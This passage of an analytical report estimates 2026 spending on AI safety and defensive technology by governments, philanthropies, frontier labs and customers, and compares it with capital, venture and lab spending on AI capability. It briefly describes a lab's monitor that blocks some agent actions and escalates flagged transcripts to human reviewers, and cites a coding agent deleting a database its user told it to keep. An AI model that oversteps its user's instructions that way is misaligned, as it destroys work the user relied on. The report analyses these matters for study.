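But the age of these organizations is also a reason to leave them out. BARDA dates from 2006, CEPI from 2017 and CISA from 2018, before capable chatbots existed. Governments budgeted these billions for threats other than advanced AI. Much of the money also buys routine services, such as monitoring networks and replacing expired drugs. Those services keep protection at its present level, which may not be enough if attackers improve.

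Whether to count the older budgets depends on the question. They belong in an estimate of how much protection society is buying. Changes in those budgets are a better measure of whether governments are responding to AI, and in the United States the largest proposed change is a cut. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the administration wants to cut about $707 million from CISA in fiscal 2027. That is 44 times the increase it requested for CAISI. According to MeriTalk, CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025.

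The administration's budget office says the cut would return CISA to its core mission, and accuses the agency of having cared more about censorship than about protecting critical systems. If some of the $707 million was buying no protection, the loss to defense would be smaller than that. But almost all of it would have to be waste for the administration's two proposals to leave the country better defended overall. Congress may reject the cut.

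### Why military AI stays out

Neither tier includes military AI budgets. Defense ministries pay for attack as well as protection, and much of their AI spending goes to weapons, including drones that choose their own targets. Military spending would also dominate the totals. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* proposed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, within a military and intelligence budget of nearly $1.1 trillion. Adding just that $6.2 billion would multiply the narrow total by about 40 and more than double the broad one.

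The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Joni Ernst at a hearing in May, describing the administration's request to raise the budget of one Pentagon group for autonomous weapons from $225 million to $55 billion. But the Senate draft includes only an additional $3 billion for that group. A total for defensive technology that included military spending would therefore depend mainly on how many drones Congress decided to buy.

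The exclusion leaves out some things that are defensive in the ordinary sense. The $6.2 billion includes $2 billion for a task force that protects against enemy drones. Buterin lists missile shields under physical defense, and the same draft has $35.6 billion for air and missile defense. But a missile interceptor can't stop a virus, fix a security hole in a hospital's network, or make an AI system behave as intended. Although DARPA belongs to the Pentagon, its contest is an exception because the contest's purpose was to produce repair tools for civilian software.

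### The Brookings count of federal AI contracts

The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has published the most detailed public count of US government purchases labelled as AI. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, collected 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under them. The contracts' potential value, meaning their total cost if agencies used every option and placed every order allowed, was $91.8 billion.

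The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion of the potential value, or 98.9 percent. The Department of Health and Human Services has $138 million and NASA has $45 million. Figures in the tens of billions for "federal AI spending" are therefore mostly military, and they are upper limits.

A keyword search of government contracts for AI can't show how much the government spends on defensive technology, because it does not separate a program that patches hospital software from one that guides a missile or drafts memos. It also misses contracts that involve AI without mentioning it. Grants and the salaries of government scientists are left out too, so most of CAISI's work would not appear.

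Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose 966 percent, or nearly elevenfold, from their previous count, but that count covered about 20 months and the new one covers about 30. Per month, obligations rose about sevenfold, from about $34 million to $240 million. Some of that increase may reflect officials putting "AI" in more contract descriptions.

The breakdown by industry is less reliable. The analysis attributes 98 percent of federal AI spending to two industry categories, but the obligations it reports for new contracts in those categories total only $383 million, about 5 percent of the $7.2 billion. Many contracts have no industry code yet, so the 98 percent figure probably covers only contracts that have one.

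### The narrow and broad totals

The table gives annual amounts in millions of dollars. The broad total includes the narrow one.

| Program | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 82 | official plan for 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI | 20 | £59 million over an assumed four years |
| CAISI | 11 | official base budget |
| ARPA-H hospital patching | 13 | $50 million over an assumed four years |
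| DARPA software contest | 0 | ended in 2025 |
| Canadian institute | 7 | C$50 million over five years |
| EU and Japanese institutes | 20 | guess |
| **Narrow total** | **153** | |
| CISA | 2,900 | fiscal 2024 |
| BARDA and stockpile purchases | 1,800 | fiscal 2024 |
| CEPI | 500 | midpoint of $300 million and $700 million |
| NIST cybersecurity and privacy | 88 | fiscal 2026 |
| **Broad total** | **5,441** | |

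Counting all of NIST's AI work and the largest possible public share of the Alignment Project would raise the narrow total to about $227 million.

The narrow total may soon rise while the broad total falls. If Britain spread its October package evenly over three years and Congress granted CAISI's full increase, the narrow total would more than double, to about $325 million a year. That figure excludes £65 million of the British package for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, which belongs in the broad tier. If Congress also accepted the cut to CISA, the broad total would fall by about $500 million.

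## How much do companies spend on safety and security?

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, will probably spend about $2 billion on safety work in 2026. The defensible range is $0.9 billion to $3.5 billion, and it depends heavily on one company's data for one week. Customers will spend about $51 billion on AI cybersecurity, but most of that money protects the customers themselves.

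Totals for defensive technology usually cover only philanthropies and governments, because those publish their grants and budgets. Leaving out companies understates defensive spending. If a hospital pays for software to detect intruders on its network, that spending doesn't appear in any foundation's grant list or agency's budget. Leaving out companies' defensive work also overstates capability investment if the total includes labs' entire research budgets, because those budgets include safety research.

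### Six percent of one company's research computing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power (compute) it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. It published the estimate in September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. The company tracks compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

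Converting the share into dollars requires Anthropic's research computing bill. The company's filing to sell shares to the public, described by Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put its spending on compute at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Suppose research took two thirds:

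1. Two thirds of $8.9 billion is about $5.9 billion.
2. Six percent of $5.9 billion is about $356 million.
3. Doubling that for the full year gives about $710 million.

If research took only half of the compute, the estimate for safety computing is about $530 million. Either way, one company's safety computing costs roughly as much as the $635 million that all philanthropies promised for defensive technology in 2025. Doubling the half-year figure to estimate a full year probably gives too low a number, because compute spending is growing quickly. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research compute for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion, less than the $5.9 billion estimated here for six months of 2026.

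A week is a short sample, however. Suppose a lab is using 100 units of research computing, including 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. When the run ends and its chips sit idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6 to 10 percent, although the lab is doing no more safety work. A single week also can't show a trend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if labs agreed to slow down. The company plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor those numbers.

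Compute is also a poor measure of safety effort. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Twenty people studying why a model lied might use very few chips, and the 6 percent excludes their salaries. Salaries are a large part of the budget. R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, which leaves about $3.8 billion for everything except compute. If safety also took 6 percent of that $3.8 billion, Anthropic's total safety spending would be about $1.2 billion a year, though safety's share of salaries could easily be higher.

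Some protective computing may fall outside the research category. Anthropic runs a system that checks what its AI agents are about to do and can stop them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions. A second system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. This checking uses chips, and an accountant could reasonably book the cost as research, security or part of the cost of running agents.

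### Which work counts as safety?

A lab's safety work and its product work are often the same work. Training models to follow instructions, for example, makes them less dangerous and easier to sell. If a coding agent deletes a database that its user told it to keep, that is both an alignment failure and a product defect, and one fix may correct both.

Two proposals from November 2026 would count work that advances both safety and capabilities as capability work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) include any computing that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather misclassify harmless work as capability work than let capability work pass as safety. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly. They want companies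 to be able to use their remaining compute on safety, so they reject the simplest rule, which would treat everything an AI company does as capability work.

Both proposals are meant to slow AI down by limiting the compute for capability research. A strict rule suits that purpose because a lab under such a limit would have a strong incentive to relabel capability research as safety research. In an estimate of defensive spending, the same rule gives a minimum. Suppose a lab spends $5 million on research useful only for safety, $80 million on research useful only for capability and $15 million on research useful for both. Safety's share is 5 percent under the strict rule and 20 percent under a generous one.

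The choice of categories matters nearly as much. Dean and Larsen give a made-up company disclosure in which capability research uses 64 percent of all compute, other research 4 percent, and misuse monitoring 4 percent. Other research is then about 6 percent of all research, which happens to match Anthropic's figure. Counting the misuse monitoring as safety and including it in the total raises the share to 11 percent, with no change in what the company does.

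Dean and Larsen believe that thorough auditing could limit the error in such disclosures to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6 percentage points of a company's compute, the possible error is as large as Anthropic's whole safety share. An audit with that much error could expose a large hidden training run but could not show whether safety's share had risen from 6 percent to 8 percent.

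Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that every lab regularly report how it divides its compute among AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. For now, estimates for the other labs have to start from how many people they employ.

### Counting the staff

The best-known headcount comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). She wrote in March that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in their jobs looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short online summary of the column, gives the count as about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 employees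 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

Companies vary widely around the average. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those figures are comparable with Olson's, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 safety staff between them, which seems low for two companies with large safety research programs.

The definition of safety staff may explain the figure. As Mentat points out, alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, handling abuse by users, and policy are different jobs, and it is unclear which of them the count includes. Counting only full-time safety staff also leaves out an engineer who spends half the week on safeguards. The count is also becoming outdated. Days after the column appeared, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce during the year. Unless it hired safety staff just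 as fast, the percentage has fallen.

Olson's 3.4 percent doesn't contradict Anthropic's 6 percent. Olson's figure is a share of all employees at four companies, including salespeople and lawyers, while Anthropic's is a share of one company's research computing.

### An estimate for the labs

Combining the two kinds of evidence gives a rough total for 2026. The low and middle cases assume that each of Olson's 373 people costs $1 million a year in pay, shares and overhead, or $373 million in total. The cost per person is a guess, and so are all the assumptions about the other labs' computing.

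| Case | What it assumes | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Anthropic's safety compute costs $530 million; the other labs use none | $0.9 billion |
| Middle | Anthropic's costs $710 million; OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spend half as much | $1.8 billion |
| High | All three spend 6 percent of a research budget as large as Anthropic's, salaries included | $3.5 billion |

The low case is certainly too low, because other labs do run safety experiments. The high case is not a true maximum, because it leaves out Meta, xAI, every Chinese lab, and what the companies pay to protect their own systems from theft. Even so, the middle case is about equal to the $1.8 billion that philanthropies will probably promise in 2026, and about twelve times what governments spend on AI safety and AI-based defenses.

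Most of the money in the middle case pays for computing. A charity that wants to test an idea on a very large model may be unable to afford it, while a lab's own researchers can use the company's models and chips. The lab also decides which questions they study. It has an obvious reason to sponsor work that would make its product safer, but not work that might show the product should not exist.

### Cash, credits and access for outsiders

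Labs also support defensive work by others. Some of this support is cash, but much of it is credits, which are prepaid use of the lab's own models or computers. Adding cash and credits at face value overstates what the labs give up.

Companies have given modest amounts of cash. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the British government's Alignment Project clearly pays for defensive research. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that educates the public about AI and works with politicians on safeguards, bringing its total to $40 million. That money doesn't buy defensive tools, but the philanthropic totals given earlier include policy work and campaigns. A consistent comparison would either count Anthropic's $40 million or exclude similar grants from the foundations' total. The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million is part of the philanthropic total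 and shouldn't be counted again here.

The credits have a much higher face value. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million (about $267 million) in credits as part of the British government's October package. Smaller programs are for individual researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for customizing models. Twenty grants of the maximum size would total $1 million. One suggested project is to train a model to get better at defending computers without getting much better at attacking them, which is close to what Buterin means by defensive acceleration.

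Credits cost a company less than their list price. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and a gross margin of 40 percent in 2025, so it spent about $2.7 billion on computing to serve its customers. At that margin, $50,000 in credits costs about $30,000 to provide, and the British package costs at most $160 million. The cost is lower if recipients leave some credits unused. Recipients may also value credits below list price, because they can't use them to pay a salary or buy a rival's service. The companies may gain customers who keep paying after the credits run out.

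Early access to a model is even harder to price. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a limited group of cyber defenders access to its Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. In its first public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) says that defenders using Claude have found more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software. Early access mainly gave defenders time, which the list price of the computing they used would not measure.

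### What customers pay for protection

The largest sums come from ordinary buyers of security products. In May 2026, the market research firm Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide AI spending and listed cybersecurity separately. The table gives its figures in billions of dollars, with three small categories combined as "other".

| Category | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 975.6 | 1,431.5 | 1,890.3 |
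| AI services | 436.4 | 585.5 | 759.4 |
| AI software | 282.9 | 453.2 | 638.4 |
| **AI cybersecurity** | **25.9** | **51.3** | **86.0** |
| AI models | 15.5 | 32.6 | 59.2 |
| Other | 28.7 | 41.5 | 60.0 |
| Total | 1,764.9 | 2,595.7 | 3,493.4 |

Spending on AI cybersecurity is forecast to nearly double in 2026 and grow by another two thirds in 2027. The category probably covers both products that use AI to protect computers and products that protect AI systems from attack. It also seems to include the full price of ordinary security products that now have AI features, since customers are forecast to spend more on AI cybersecurity than on AI models. That would be odd if the category contained only new tools built around such models. Organizations also buy plenty of security that involves no AI, so their total spending on protection is higher than $51.3 billion.

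Spending on AI cybersecurity can grow without an equal growth in protection. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger than Existential Risk* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes companies moving their security budgets from older software to AI tools. Suppose a bank replaces a $1 million contract for an older product with a $1.2 million contract for one that uses AI. AI cybersecurity spending rises by $1.2 million, but the bank's total security spending rises by only $200,000.

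Protection can also improve while spending falls. Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the computing company Modal, told Dotan and colleagues that his firm uses AI models to partly replace expensive outside security consultants. Another founder said continuous monitoring had been too expensive until AI made it worthwhile. A third pointed out that many of the flaws these tools fix are in old systems, so spending could jump during the cleanup and then decline. If that happens, lower spending in a few years might mean that defenders had succeeded.

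Some of the $51.3 billion will also pay for more capable AI. Dotan and colleagues expect cyber defense to become a major line of business for OpenAI and Anthropic, and note the irony of buying solutions from companies that helped cause the problem. When a power company pays one of them to look for vulnerabilities in its network, the payment is defensive spending, but the AI company can use the revenue to train a stronger model.

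### Who benefits from a private purchase?

Most security purchases protect the buyer. A hospital that installs better monitoring keeps its own patients' records safer, but a thief who can't get in may try a clinic with less money to spend on security. Volunteers who maintain free software have no security budget, even if thousands of companies depend on their code.

Some purchases do help others. If a bank's AI tool finds a security flaw in a widely used program and the maker fixes it, everyone who installs the update is safer. Criminals also have fewer infected computers from which to launch further attacks. But the bank gets only a small part of these benefits, so it has little reason to pay for them. It will scan the software it uses and stop when more scanning no longer reduces its own losses.

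Customers have even less reason to pay for public goods such as sewage monitoring and alignment research. A business will pay for an AI model that follows its instructions today, but probably not for research on whether far more capable models would still follow human instructions.

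## How much is invested in making AI more capable?

Estimates of investment in AI capability for 2026 range from about $44 billion to $957 billion, depending on what is counted. The $957 billion is a forecast of capital spending at nine large technology companies. The $44 billion is a rough estimate of what OpenAI and Anthropic will spend on computing for research and training.

The table gives four measures, from widest to narrowest, in billions of dollars.

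| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of nine companies | 465 | 957 |
| Venture investment in AI companies | 259 | about 300, through May |
| All spending by OpenAI and Anthropic | 47 | at least 102 |
| Their computing for research and training | 12 | 44 |

The rows overlap heavily, so adding them together gives a meaningless total.

### Data centers and chips

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For the full year, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. These forecasts total $720 billion to $740 billion, the same range as in *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*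 (EconoTimes, 2026). The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they will reach that range if they spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

In January the same companies' plans came to about $640 billion, so ratios calculated early in the year are already out of date.

The market research firm TrendForce also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies: ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It forecasts capital spending of $957 billion for 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That is a rise of 106 percent, which implies about $465 billion for 2025.

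Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, with $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, going to its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, and the rest to its other businesses. (Fitzgerald gives the cloud share as 73 percent, which doesn't match his own dollar figures.) The cloud division also runs ordinary websites and databases. Alphabet told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex was for technical infrastructure to support its AI investments, but gave no exact share. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that part of the big companies' AI capex pays for data center leases, power contracts and upkeep rather than new computing power.

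Much of the AI hardware also serves customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google expects just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business this year. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI computing for recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Better recommendations do not help anyone design a pathogen, although they may be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta.

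Capex can also understate AI investment. Meta owns 20 percent of two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Other investors are paying the remaining $33 billion or so, which won't appear in Meta's capex even though the buildings are for Meta, which will start leasing them in 2028 and 2029.

Another problem is that the assets last for years. Alphabet spent about 65 percent of its third-quarter infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35 percent on data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. If all of the $51.4 billion it spent on capex in those three months followed that pattern, each year of use would cost about $5.6 billion for the equipment and $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion for the buildings, or $6 billion to $8 billion in total. A charity's grant for researchers' salaries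 leaves no asset on a balance sheet once the researchers have been paid.

### Money raised from investors

Investors put $258.7 billion of venture capital into AI companies in 2025, or 61 percent of all venture investment, according to *The AI Race* (2026), a personal website that compiles industry statistics. The figure probably comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the site lists among its sources. For the first quarter of 2026, the site reports $239 billion, or 81 percent of all venture investment, citing the company database Crunchbase. The two sources may define an AI company differently, so comparing their figures gives only a rough estimate of growth.

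Four deals made up most of the quarter's investment. OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion, xAI $20 billion and the self-driving taxi company Waymo $16 billion, for a total of $188 billion. Other AI companies worldwide raised the remaining $51 billion. Because the quarterly total depends so much on a few deals, it can fall sharply in the next quarter even if companies keep building AI at the same pace.

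Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the private-market research firm Sacra. Adding that to the first quarter gives $304 billion, which leaves out every other deal since March but may include some older money. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post about the May deal, notes that $15 billion of the $65 billion came from investments that large cloud providers had already promised. If a database recorded those promises when the companies made them, adding the full $65 billion would count the $15 billion twice.

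Venture investment is a poor measure of spending because companies can save the money they raise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It raised $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Very little of the $95 billion has paid for research so far, though Anthropic could use it to build a great deal later.

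Venture funding will also become a less useful measure as the largest labs go public. It excludes money raised by selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, so it could fall in a quarter when a lab raised more than ever.

### What the labs spend

The labs' own accounts avoid this problem. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at $9.7 billion by adding the company's expected revenue of $4.5 billion to its expected loss of $5.2 billion, both taken from a press report. The total consists of the $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.7 billion for serving customers mentioned earlier, plus $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

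Anthropic's later filings support the computing part of this estimate. The company spent $4.4 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2025, including about $2.0 billion in the third quarter. Epoch's estimate of $6.8 billion for the year would require another $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is plausible for a company growing that quickly.

The total looks too low. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion, so its costs must have been above $12.5 billion, almost $3 billion more than Epoch estimated. One likely reason is that the $5.2 billion loss excluded interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Companies often also leave stock-based pay out of such projections.

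For 2026 there are quarterly figures, in billions of dollars. The first-quarter costs come from subtracting the second quarter from the published half-year totals.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Operating expenses | Of which computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 17.5 | 9.9 |

If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its expenses for the year will come to $52 billion, including about $29 billion for computing. This estimate is probably too low, because the company's computing costs are rising quickly. They grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

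Higher spending doesn't always mean more capability, as two items in Anthropic's third-quarter results show. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on computers rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than the same capacity under long contracts. Some of the increase in its computing bill therefore reflects higher prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, explains that another $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. If any of those donations go to AI safety groups, that part of the charge counts as defensive spending.

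Losses are even less reliable than expenses as a guide to investment. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs. But Sacra's breakdown shows that $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The recorded value of those notes rose because investors thought the company was worth more, so this part of the loss was not money spent on chips.

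OpenAI is larger. It had costs of $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to an audited statement cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The writer Ed Zitron made the statement public, and the Financial Times verified it. About $16 billion of the costs went to computing, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

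Together, the two companies spent about $47 billion in 2025 and will spend at least $102 billion in 2026. For OpenAI, the 2026 figure includes only computing, so the true total is higher. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have no comparable accounts because their parent companies don't report them separately. The Chinese labs that publish accounts spend far less. Z.ai had expenses of $312 million in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax had $314 million in the first nine months.

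### Anthropic's $895 billion

Many headlines give a far larger figure for Anthropic, and that figure has changed several times. In September, Almazora reported a computing bill of $518 billion. A month later, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the company's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Downing and Mowshowitz gave about $800 billion. By November 2 the total was $895.4 billion.

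Some of the growth was real, since Anthropic kept signing contracts. For example, its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week. The rest probably comes from which contracts each writer counted. Forlini lists two groups of deals separately from the headline range: $125.2 billion in rent for data centers dedicated to Anthropic, and up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX. Adding both to the range gives $788 billion to $813 billion, close to the $800 billion in the other two accounts.

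All of these are commitments, and the payments run until 2045. Sacra gives the schedule:

- $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026.
- About $378 billion more falls due by the end of 2030.
- Nearly all of the remaining $448 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045.

The full $895 billion is about 13 times Anthropic's yearly commitment, so $69.8 billion is the right figure to compare with one year of charitable giving, though even that includes computers for serving customers. Using Alphabet's total commitments would also overstate its yearly spending. It reported $924 billion in future purchases at the end of September, more than four times its expected capital spending for 2026.

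### Research and training

The narrowest measure counts only the computing that labs use to develop new models. It excludes salaries and the chips used to answer customers' questions.

If research takes two thirds of Anthropic's computing bill, as assumed earlier, it will cost about $19 billion of the $29 billion expected for 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. OpenAI's research share would then be $8 billion of the $16 billion it spent in 2025 and, if the split stays the same, $25 billion of the $50 billion planned for 2026. On these assumptions, research computing at the two companies comes to about $12 billion in 2025 and $44 billion in 2026.

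Other labs do research too, and Epoch's estimates of their computing power allow a guess at how much. The table shows these estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Lab | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
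| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 |

OpenAI and Anthropic had a little under half of the five labs' total computing power. If the other three pay similar prices and devote a similar share to research, all five will spend about $90 billion on research computing in 2026. This estimate is probably too high, because Google makes its own chips and because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole.

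Epoch AI thinks these five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. They had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch estimates that 16 million were running worldwide at the time if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six, which puts the labs' share at 38 percent or 51 percent. If the labs used half of their chips for research, only a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI computing was used to develop frontier models. The rest was used to serve the labs' customers, run smaller companies' models, generate video, control robots or recommend things to buy.

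Frontier labs' share of the world's computing power is likely to rise. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world's total has tripled. Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent and these growth rates continue, they will have 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. Capex would then be a much better measure of the computing power available to frontier labs than it is now.

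Research computing has its own weaknesses as a measure. It includes safety research, which was about 6 percent of Anthropic's total in one week of July. Labs also decide for themselves what counts as research. When an Anthropic engineer uses Claude to write the code for the next Claude, the company could reasonably record the computing as research or as ordinary use of a finished product. The measure also leaves out the fact that serving customers pays for the next round of research. A lab that stopped serving them could not keep up its research for long.

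The cost of a model's final training run would be too narrow a measure of investment in AI capability. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

### One dollar, counted three times

The same dollar can count as venture investment when an investor buys a lab's shares, as lab spending when the lab rents chips, and as capex when the cloud company uses the rent to buy more chips, as in the earlier example of the rented data center. Adding the 2026 figures of $957 billion for capex, $304 billion for venture investment and $102 billion for lab spending would give almost $1.4 trillion, but that total could count some dollars more than once.

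Investors can also get some of their money back as payment for computing. Amazon contributed $5 billion to Anthropic's May round. Anthropic had already paid Amazon Web Services $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. Amazon can spend those payments on its next data center. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and buy its models. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, which received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025.

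The overlap between capex and lab spending is hard to subtract because the cost of the same chips appears in different years. A cloud company usually buys chips first and earns the money back over several years. If it spends $6 on chips in 2026 and rents them to a lab at cost for six years, capex rises by $6 in 2026, while the lab's spending rises by $1 a year from 2026 through 2031. The two measures therefore overlap by only $1 in 2026.

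Some large deals don't appear in figures for capex or venture investment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The money is a loan, so it isn't venture investment. The new company isn't one of TrendForce's nine, so its purchases aren't in the $957 billion. The cost of the chips appears only in Anthropic's accounts, gradually, as it pays rent. Five data center projects for Anthropic have borrowed another $15.2 billion in much the same way.

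These loans also come with guarantees that are easy to mistake for investment. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion loan if Anthropic stops paying. Counting both the loan and the guarantee would nearly double the apparent size of the deal, even though Broadcom may never have to pay anything.

### Forecasts for 2027

TrendForce expects the nine companies it tracks to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, an increase of 60 percent, where it previously forecast 50 percent. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest American companies alone will probably spend $1 trillion. Amazon has told investors that it will spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly", but neither has given a figure.

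OpenAI forecast internally that its data center capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip. At that price, expanding to 12 gigawatts would cost about $384 billion over two years. OpenAI rents nearly all of its computers, so most of that would appear in other companies' capital spending.

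The companies can no longer pay for this growth out of their own profits. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter because their capex exceeded the cash their businesses brought in. The four largest companies' combined free cash flow over the previous 12 months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The 2027 forecasts therefore depend on borrowing. Epoch AI does not expect a shortage of financing to be the immediate limit, since investors were willing to lend nearly $50 billion for the project Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

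Epoch thinks growth at this rate can't continue for long after 2027 unless AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically. Once OpenAI and Anthropic are using most of the world's AI chips, they can quadruple their computing power each year only if the whole industry does. Even with better chips, that would require capital spending to more than double annually from about $1 trillion in 2027.

### Which measure to use

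Capex is the best guide to how much computing power exists. It is useful for estimating AI's share of the economy, or how much hardware would go offline if governments followed Buterin's proposal to cut the world's available computing power in an emergency. It is a poor figure to compare with grants to AI safety researchers, because it includes chips used for things like recommending videos.

Venture investment is useful for studying what investors expect to be profitable. The natural comparison is with venture investment in companies that sell defensive products. That comparison would help answer Nielsen's question about how to make safety profitable, which a comparison with charitable grants cannot do.

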